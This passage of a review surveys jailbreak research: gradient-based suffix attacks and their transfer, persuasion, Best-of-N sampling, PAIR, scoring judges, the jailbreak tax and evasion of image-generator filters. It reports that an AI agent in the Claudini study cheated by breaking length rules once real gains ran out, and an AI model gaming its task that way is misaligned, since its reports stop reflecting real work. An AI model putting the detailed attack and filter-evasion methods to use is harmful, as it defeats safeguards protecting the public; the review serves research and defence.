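The last row allows up to four attempts per request. The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, favor the attack even more, because the researchers drew eight replies for each prompt and counted a success if any complied. Claude 2 answered only about eight of the 388 requests, even when the attacker could try every suffix. Still, the attack, developed on small open models, succeeded against commercial systems whose weights the researchers never saw.

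### Why transfer varied so much

Zou and colleagues suspected that the success rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers are known to transfer well between a model and its copy. They also found that suffixes developed on LLaMA models trained on Claude's replies transferred better, on average, than suffixes from their other sources. The choice of source model evidently matters, but an average over many targets doesn't show that resemblance is the reason. Resemblance to ChatGPT also doesn't explain the 66% success rate on PaLM 2.

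The low rate on Claude 2 may partly reflect a filter on Anthropic's chat website, which appeared to block some prompts before they reached the model, although the programming interface did not. Success on closed models also depended on the length of the search. In the run with four source models, it rose during roughly the first half of the 500 rounds and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models kept decreasing slightly. The later rounds were fitting the suffix to peculiarities of the source models.

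Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, challenged the broader claim. They ran GCG with the same combinations of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They used a less repetitive set of requests and had another model judge whether replies were harmful, while the earlier study had relied on string matching. After subtracting each model's success rate without a suffix, they found that the suffixes did not raise the success rate on average for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling, all of which had been trained for safety with preference learning. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating sample replies were much easier to attack.

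Suffixes did not transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction, even though the models are closely related. Suffixes computed directly on the 13B model raised the attack success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Their results suggest that universal transfer occurs with some suffixes and some targets, rather than being a general property of the method. They added that better suffixes might exist and that GCG might not find them reliably.

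A low success rate for GCG can come from a weak search rather than strong refusals. In *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), GCG succeeded on 1.9% of requests with Llama 3 8B and 5.0% with Gemma 2 9B, while removing several refusal directions from the same models' activations succeeded on 88.1% and 96.3%.

### Suffixes that work beyond their own request

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that the search often misses suffixes that would work. They computed a separate suffix for each of 50 requests on a single model, then tried every suffix on every request. On Llama 2, suffixes succeeded on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

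This is the opposite of what one would expect. If GCG found the best possible suffix for each request, no borrowed suffix could do better. Zou and colleagues' results for Llama 2 had already hinted at the problem, because their tailored suffixes worked on 56% of requests and their shared one on 88% of those it was optimized for. Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to luck in the search, to differences between the starting requests and to a loss that is a poor guide to whether the model will comply. Fewer than 10% of suffixes were strongly universal, but an attacker needs only one and can find it by computing 50 and testing them. (The researchers picked the winners on the same 50 requests that they used to score them, which flatters these particular figures. They used fresh requests in their later tests.)

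An attack suffix optimized for one request can also work on hundreds of others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimized 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

The explanation involves attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones in a language model. Chat software inserts a few standard tokens between the user's text and the reply to mark the start of the assistant's turn. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens, and nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the reply itself made them fail only occasionally. The researchers also copied the attention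 output at the standard tokens from successful attacks into failed ones on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

They then measured what share of the attention output at the last standard token came from each part of the prompt. With an ordinary suffix, the request contributed a substantial share. With a successful GCG suffix, the suffix contributed nearly all of the output in some layers, and the request almost none. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to dominate more, with a correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest. When a suffix dominates this much, its effect depends little on the request, which would explain why it works on so many.

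Changing the amount of domination changed how often suffixes worked, so the relationship is more than a correlation. When the researchers rewarded domination during the search, the average suffix's success rate rose from 11.2% to 20.9% of requests on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. When they weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the standard tokens, the success rate of a set of existing suffixes fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2 and to 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on general tests dropped by about two points at most. An attacker who computed new suffixes against the altered model might do better.

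The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found gives another view of the same process. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, computed 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models. For each pairing of a suffix with a request, they measured how far the suffix moved the model's activations away from refusal:

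push = r·a(request) − r·a(request + suffix)

Here r is the refusal direction and a is the activation at the end of the user's turn. In all four models, a suffix with a larger push was more likely to work on requests it was not made for. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original made little difference. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, the harder model to attack, also worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. So transfer depends on both what the suffix does and how easy the target model is to attack.

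### Transfer to models of 2024 and 2025

Huang and colleagues turned the refusal direction into part of the attack. Their loss, called IRIS, is

L = −(1 − β) · ln p(target) + β · Σ (r̂·h)²

The first term is the usual one, but its target is a reply the model generated while the researchers suppressed its refusal direction. The second term penalizes any activation along the refusal direction r̂ at the last input token, where h denotes the model's activations. The weight β balances the two terms, and 0.75 worked best. With white-box access to Llama 3, the new loss raised the success rate of tailored suffixes from 2% to 58%.

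The researchers then took the best suffix found on Llama 3 and sent it to OpenAI's models with 50 new requests. They did the same with AutoDAN, an automated attack that starts from a jailbreak written by a person and alters it. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG with IRIS | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
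| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90 | 52 | 76 | 86 |

The test used 50 requests, so a rate of 2% means one success. The original algorithm, plain GCG, had almost stopped transferring to OpenAI's newer models, and more attempts barely helped. Even when all 50 suffixes were tried on each request, it succeeded on only 2% with GPT-4o. The new loss restored part of the effect, and starting from human-written text added much more. The 76% on GPT-4o depended on that text, so it would be misleading to quote it as the success rate of computed gibberish, which was at best 22%.

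For models released in 2025, the evidence covers only the start of the year. The best attack that began from human writing succeeded on 66% of requests with OpenAI's o3-mini and 90% with DeepSeek's reasoning model. Plain GCG suffixes failed on every request with o3-mini, even with 50 attempts per request. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but this evidently did not protect them from the stronger attack. None of these studies measured transfer to a flagship model from late 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how often a suffix found on an open model would work on today's leading chatbots. The results for GPT-4o and o3-mini suggest that the original 2023 GCG algorithm would achieve little, but they are a poor guide to how well its successors would do.

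### Can a filter catch gibberish?

An obvious objection is that no real user writes like this, so a service could simply reject strange text. The usual proposal is a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10; if the probability is 0.0001, the perplexity is 10,000. Random strings have higher perplexity than ordinary sentences, so the filter blocks anything above a chosen threshold.

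Zou and colleagues argued against detectors in general, saying that such defenses had always failed in image recognition because attackers learned to fool the detector and the classifier together. They did not test a perplexity filter. In principle, an attacker can use the same strategy with text by adding the suffix's perplexity to the loss, so that the search prefers replacements that read more naturally. This leaves fewer strings to choose from and probably makes the attack weaker or slower. The strategy is also much easier to use against a filter the attacker can run than against a commercial one whose model and threshold are secret.

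Zou and colleagues noticed that some suffixes contained readable fragments instructing the model to begin with roughly the opening the target specified. Such fragments seemed more likely in suffixes optimized on several requests and models. Attacks that start from human-written text are even harder for a perplexity filter to detect, and in Huang and colleagues' tests they also transferred best. A strict threshold can also block harmless input, since a language model may assign low probability to computer code, encoded data and text in less common languages.

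It therefore makes sense for a company to put a perplexity filter in front of a chatbot, particularly to hinder people who copy a published suffix. Filters do stop some attacks; Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface for its o1 models rejected some of their prompts before they reached the model. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out such a filter.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

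Researchers have published more than 30 variations on GCG and related methods since 2023. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new ones. The researchers gave an agent, in most runs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the code and scores of 33 existing methods. The agent wrote optimizers that search for jailbreaks, not the jailbreaks themselves. In each of about 100 rounds, it proposed a new algorithm, wrote the program, ran it within a fixed computing budget and studied the result.

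One set of runs attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier. The suffix had to make the classifier skip its reasoning and label a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method got 47.5% of these past the classifier, while the best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it. The existing methods had reached lower losses on the training request but did worse on the new ones.

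In the other main experiment, the agent practiced making small open models produce ten random tokens, a task unrelated to safety. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the task mostly rewards good optimization. The researchers then ran the resulting algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that its developers had trained to ignore commands hidden in untrusted text, such as a web page it is asked to summarize. The best algorithm forced the model to write a particular word in all 50 tests, while the best existing method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The algorithm carried over to the new model, but it still needed that model's weights to compute a new suffix. Forcing one harmless word is also far easier than getting a full set of dangerous instructions.

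The agents mostly combined and tuned published ideas, and they depended heavily on the library of 33 methods. Claude's best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Some agents also cheated. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began using suffixes longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. These tricks lowered the training loss but did not help on the held-out requests.

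*Claudini* does not test whether its attacks transfer to closed chatbots, and its algorithms all require gradients. Its results therefore apply most directly to open-weight models and classifiers, where an attacker no longer needs much expertise to improve on published methods. They also make resistance to GCG weaker evidence that a model is robust, since an AI agent can now improve on that 2023 algorithm within a hundred attempts.

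## Attacks through the chat window, and how their success is scored

Most chatbot users have only black-box access, meaning they can type prompts and read the replies. An attacker with this access can still choose the prompt's wording, language and length, and the number of attempts. Researchers have tested attacks built on each of these choices and reported success rates from a few percent to 100%. The rates vary partly because the attacks and models differ, but a surprising amount of the variation comes from how the researchers counted successes.

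### Role-play and persuasion

A role-play prompt puts a request inside a story or gives the model a character to play. People share these prompts in online communities, so a developer can collect and train against them. Anthropic had probably done so with Claude by 2023. Persuasion is harder to train against because honest users also flatter, cite authorities and mention what other people do.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on language models the way psychologists test it on people. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published by the Wharton School, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make one of six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. In the authority pair,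 for example, the person asking was either a famous scientist or a stranger. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in all. Another model graded each reply as a refusal, partial compliance (naming chemicals but withholding details such as quantities) or full compliance, and two people checked a sample of its grades.

Persuasion raised the compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%:

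| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity, such as family) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. But compliance with the control prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than most of the persuasion effects. The control for commitment was the bare question, and its 47% compliance rate was higher than the rates for four of the seven persuasive prompts (authority, liking, reciprocity and unity). The researchers had also picked substances that, in a pilot test, the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, so neither overall figure measures how often these models refuse dangerous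 requests in general.

The earlier *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini, an increase from about 33% to 72%. The three newer models reason before they answer, and their reasoning sometimes mentioned the persuasion. But the earlier study also used easier requests, such as asking the model to insult the user, so reasoning may not fully explain the smaller effect on the newer models.

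### Other languages, long prompts and gradual requests

One simple attack that exploits mismatched generalization is to translate the request into a language that is rare in refusal training, then translate the reply back. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried this with Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani on three small open models. They sent 50 requests to each model and kept the best of the four replies to each request. The attack worked 96.0% of the time when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when the reply also had to be specific and convincing. By that stricter standard, the same requests in plain English worked 8.0% of the time. Replies that didn't answer the request explain much of the gap between the two scores. In a check of 50 replies from the model Vicuna, 31 merely translated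 the request back into English.

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real request at the end. This is close to the attack in Wolf and colleagues' proof. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) put 100 such exchanges in front of each of 159 harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model complied with 6.3% of the requests, compared with 0.6% when they sent each plain request once. Many-shot prompts alone were thus a weak attack on that model, but they became much stronger when combined with repeated attempts.

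An attacker can also use earlier turns of a conversation to make the model more likely to comply. In Crescendo, one of the earliest multi-turn attacks, the attacker starts with neutral questions and moves step by step toward the forbidden one. The commitment test in the Wharton experiments is a two-step version of this, in which the researchers asked first about a related substance that the models were more willing to discuss and then about the target. It had the largest effect of the seven techniques tested. If an earlier refusal makes the attacker's task harder, as Wolf and colleagues' theory implies, an earlier helpful answer presumably makes it easier.

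### A second model as the attacker

Writing and revising prompts by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it with a second language model. The best-known method is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacker model rewrites the request, perhaps as fiction or an emotional appeal, and sends it to the target. A judge model scores the reply. The attacker model then uses the reply to revise its prompt, and this repeats until the judge scores a reply as a successful jailbreak or the attack reaches its query limit.

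PAIR had modest success in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, who used a small open model as the attacker and allowed three parallel searches of up to three rounds each. By their stricter standard, it succeeded on 8% of requests to Llama 2 7B, 20% to Qwen3 8B and 34% to Vicuna 7B. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The two most effective were PAIR and a method that chose from a list of persuasion techniques, both of which used a language model to rewrite the request.

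A stronger attacker model can plan a whole conversation, and by 2025 researchers were using reasoning models in this role. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026) automated a multi-turn attack that, unlike Crescendo, stays close to the forbidden subject from the start. The attacker model invents a harmless reason for asking and keeps to it. After each reply, it picks out the passage that best fits both the cover story and the real goal, and builds the next question on it. One reply may contain several such passages, so the search branches. Wang and colleagues report high success rates against GPT-5 with reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

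Wang and colleagues also found a failure that many tests would miss. A model trained for safe completion may decline a question but offer a related answer that is itself harmful, which they call para-jailbreaking. A judge that looked only for a refusal would score this reply as safe, so their judge checks the direct answer and the alternative separately and counts the attack as successful if either is harmful. This broader definition is harder to apply, because deciding whether loosely related information would help someone do harm takes more expertise than spotting a direct answer.

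### Best-of-N

PAIR uses each refusal to improve the next prompt. Best-of-N, the main subject of Hughes and colleagues' paper, ignores refusals and relies on chance:

1. Take a harmful request and make random changes to it, such as scrambling letters, switching capitals and altering a few characters, while keeping it readable.
2. Send it to the model and have a classifier grade the reply.
3. If the reply is not harmful, go back to the original request and make new random changes. Stop at the first success or after N attempts.

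With N at 10,000, the method succeeded on 89% of the 159 requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 100 attempts, the rate was 41% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. Similar methods also worked on pictures of the requests, by varying backgrounds and fonts, and on spoken requests, by varying speed and noise. All these models date from 2024, and the researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter. Their counting was more careful than most because people reviewed every reply that the classifier flagged, although they accepted partial answers that contained relevant information.

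No particular scrambling seems to be responsible. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. They also tried repeating the original requests without changes. After 500 attempts, Best-of-N had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as plain repetition, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, a setting that removes nearly all randomness from the model's choice of words, Best-of-N lost between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points and still worked. The changes to the prompt supplied enough variety. (Researchers have since used the method to extract books from chatbots as well.)

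### From 1% to a power law

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, this gives 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500.

The real curve is much flatter. If all 159 requests had been equally hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and 10,000 attempts would have broken practically every request. They broke 78%. Hughes and colleagues found that the results for most models roughly followed a power law:

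−ln(success rate) = a · N⁻ᵇ

A line through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side of the formula by about 1.9. The formula gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts and, if it continued to hold, 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

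Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both formulas can be right. They used the Best-of-N data to check that each single request does follow the simple formula. But some requests are far harder than others, and the average mixes them. Take four equal groups of requests whose chances per attempt are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

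| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| **Average** | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Within each group, the success rate rises quickly once it starts, but the average rises slowly because each tenfold increase in attempts mostly breaks the next group. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a power law with exponent b appears only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, which means the benchmark must contain very hard requests in the right proportions. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its success rate rose faster than a power law, which is consistent with the theory because every request to it succeeded within the budget, leaving no tail of very hard ones.

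The exact shape is still in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, modeled the difficulty of requests with a distribution in which extremely hard ones are rarer than the power law requires. The exponent then grows slowly with the number of attempts. Fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt, the model predicted results at 10,000. If Biroli is right, forecasts from a fixed power law underestimate how often a very persistent attacker succeeds. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did fall short for the models that ended with the highest success rates. However, Biroli's tests used open models with 3 to 9 billion weights and mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of scrambling letters.

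This arithmetic assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth*, a 2026 paper on Best-of-N, describes a test in which they hardly did. One attack produced the same text every time for a given request, and the target ran at temperature zero, so a hundred "attempts" differed only because of small irregularities in how the computer batched its work. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct replies the attempts produced.

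A low failure rate per reply offers little protection by itself against someone who can keep trying. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99.99% of the time will probably comply at least once in 10,000 attempts. But a customer who sends thousands of scrambled versions of the same question is conspicuous, and account monitoring can stop the attempts long before the 10,000th, though open-weight models lack this protection.

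### Useless successes

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes 1% of useless replies for harmful ones, and its mistakes are independent, 100 useless replies will produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of their 50 requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase. The success rate was 80% according to a trained classifier, 50% according to a judge of usefulness, and about 42% according to one of the researchers, who read the replies informally. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The same model scored zero on a single attempt, so even the lowest figure suggests that its training had made harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. Nguyen and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis, since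 repeated sampling may also just produce more nonsense that gets mistaken for an answer.

Souly and colleagues showed in 2024 how much such errors matter. They tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. The original paper had shown the beginning of a reply that seemed to give instructions for building a bomb. When Souly and colleagues read complete replies, they found nothing anyone could act on.

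They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 313 requests that have checkable answers and a judge model that scores each reply by a formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse and is rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.5. A reply that agrees to help but has no content gets close to zero.

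To check the StrongREJECT judge, five people rated replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, producing 1,361 scored examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. The phrase search also tended to reverse the human ranking of the jailbreaks, with a correlation of −0.39 compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT, so it was not useful even for choosing between attacks.

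The reversal occurred because the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals also tended to damage the answers. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model already trained not to refuse, so that only its ability could change. They also tested GPT-4o on harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that made ordinary models more willing to answer generally made the answers worse.

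The models were still vulnerable to an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, with an average score of at least 0.95 on all three. Taking the highest of 37 scores also picks up some of the judge's mistakes, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

### The jailbreak tax

A judge can rate a bomb design as specific and convincing when the bomb would never work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They took mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on biology, and used a system prompt or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models decline them. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

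tax = (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

U₀ is the original model's accuracy, and U₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's own safety training and reworded arithmetic problems to involve bombs and other dangerous things. To make sure that odd wording alone did not cause mistakes, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

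The tax varied widely between attacks. Many-shot prompts barely reduced accuracy, while PAIR and a related method that searches through a tree of prompts reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics, probably because heavy rewriting obscures the question. Souly and colleagues found PAIR to be among the most effective attacks, but they used a different kind of test. StrongREJECT gives high scores to convincing answers, and a person with internet access could write good answers to its questions within an hour. In mathematics, only a correct answer counts, and one mistake in the reasoning can make it wrong. So PAIR may be effective for getting common knowledge but poor for getting difficult work.

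The best jailbreaks caused only small losses, which means the training to refuse had left the ability nearly intact. This evidence is limited because a system prompt or a short round of fine-tuning is much lighter than the training a company gives a commercial model.

Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, which gives some protection against misuse. In May 2026, four researchers at Anthropic reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that this protection was disappearing. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 disguised the text with a cipher. The researchers tried ten ways of asking the model to reason, both with each jailbreak and without one, and kept the best score in each case.

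The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the weakest and the strongest model, the latter at its maximum reasoning effort:

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
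| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The percentages are relative losses, like the jailbreak tax. Most of Opus's loss came from the cloning questions, where the ciphers turned long problems into enormous prompts. On the other four tests, it lost about 3 points on average. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

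Much of the improvement comes from better decoding. Haiku often failed to decode ciphered questions, while the Opus models could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to do more damage, with a correlation of 0.69.

The study does not overturn the 2025 result for attacks in which a second model rewrites the question, the technique that had reduced accuracy by up to 92%. All 28 jailbreaks it tested apply a fixed template or encoding instead. Because the questions were harmless, the study measured how well a model performs under a jailbreak, not whether the jailbreak defeats its refusals. Most of the 28 did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. One that did, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

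Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks lowered its scores by 40% on average. This estimate is rough because the agent repeatedly stopped using the ciphers it was supposed to use. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and their evidence supports that advice for questions with short answers.

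### Comparing rates from different papers

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when a paper's reported success rates, such as 65% for a new jailbreak and 40% for an old one, show that the new one is better. They compare this to a medical trial. Finding that more patients survive two years with a drug than survive three years without it would not show that the drug works, but papers on jailbreaks often make comparisons of that kind. Two rates are comparable only if they use the same definition of success, the same kind of requests and the same conditions for the attacker. The judge must also measure success accurately under that definition.

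Changing only the judge can turn a ranking upside down. Nguyen and colleagues had three judges score several attacks on the same 50 requests and three open models. The first looked for refusal phrases, the second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was the open model Qwen3 30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
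|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Story within a story | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

Translation ranks first in two columns and last in the third. The judges differ in more than strictness, since the classifier scored the nested stories at zero and the translations high. Nobody checked the third judge against people in this setting, and the same Qwen3 model helped write the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR, so its scores may favor those attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that conclusions depend on the judge, and that judges make more mistakes on ambiguous replies than on clear refusals.

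The number of attempts can reverse a ranking too. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies, while the nested story succeeded 32% of the time with one. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack at most five replies. The story rose to 66% and the rewriting fell to 16%. (The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of replies is not the only difference.)

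The choice of requests affects the success rate just as much. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard to get past one model were usually hard to get past others, so a benchmark with more easy requests will produce higher success rates for almost any attack. In AdvBench, which many studies use, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that works on that topic is credited with 24 successes. Another set includes a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 answered without any jailbreak.

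The 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 51.3% in the Wharton experiments measure different things. The first is the share of 159 varied requests that produced relevant harmful information at least once in 10,000 attempts. The second is the compliance rate over single conversations about six substances, which the researchers chose because the models sometimes complied with requests about them and sometimes refused. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether Best-of-N is a better attack than persuasion, or whether the newer models refuse more reliably than the older one.

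## Image generators: evaded filters, erased concepts and recovered training pictures

Many image generators lack the refusal training that chatbots get. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator released in 2022, draws something for any prompt. If it fails to produce a forbidden picture, the reason is usually a filter outside the model or an edit to its weights. Attacks on image generators therefore mostly test those safeguards rather than refusals. Chatbots that make pictures are an exception, because they can refuse a request before the generator starts.

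### From noise to picture

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, software takes a picture x, mixes it with random noise ε and has the model predict the noise:

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

When a is 1 the picture is clean, and when a is 0 only noise remains. Training adjusts the weights to make the predicted noise closer to the real noise. To create a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and has the model remove some of it at each step. The same prompt normally gives a different picture each time because the starting noise differs.

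A separate model called a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. The generator uses these at every step to remove noise in a way that fits the prompt. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

An image generator, like a chatbot service, can have filters that check the prompt and the output. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) also lists classifiers that run on embeddings among the typical protections. Developers can also edit the generator's weights to change what it draws.

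### Getting past the filters

Stable Diffusion came with an image filter whose code was public but whose list of forbidden subjects was hidden. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it blocked. The filter computes the CLIP embedding u of the finished picture and compares it with 17 fixed embeddings v, each of which stands for a forbidden subject:

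similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If any of the 17 similarities is above its threshold, the user gets a black picture. The developers had published only the embeddings, so the researchers encoded long lists of words until the results matched, much as one recovers a weak password. They identified 15 of the 17 subjects exactly and the other two almost exactly, and all 17 were sexual. Three more embeddings stood for children, and the filter became stricter when a picture resembled them.

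The filter therefore did not block violent images, including those of violence against children. Stable Diffusion also did not limit realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited in DALL·E at the time.

The safeguard against nudity was easy to defeat. Adding unrelated details to a prompt often got an explicit picture through, and one such prompt worked about half the time. Under the filter's formula, these details lower the picture's similarity to the forbidden subject. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and the forbidden subject were (1, 0), a picture at (3, 1) would have a similarity of 0.95. Unrelated details might move it to (3, 4), where the similarity is only 0.6, although the picture contains as much of the forbidden subject as before. The filter also blocked harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 attempts to show Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit,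 but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz.

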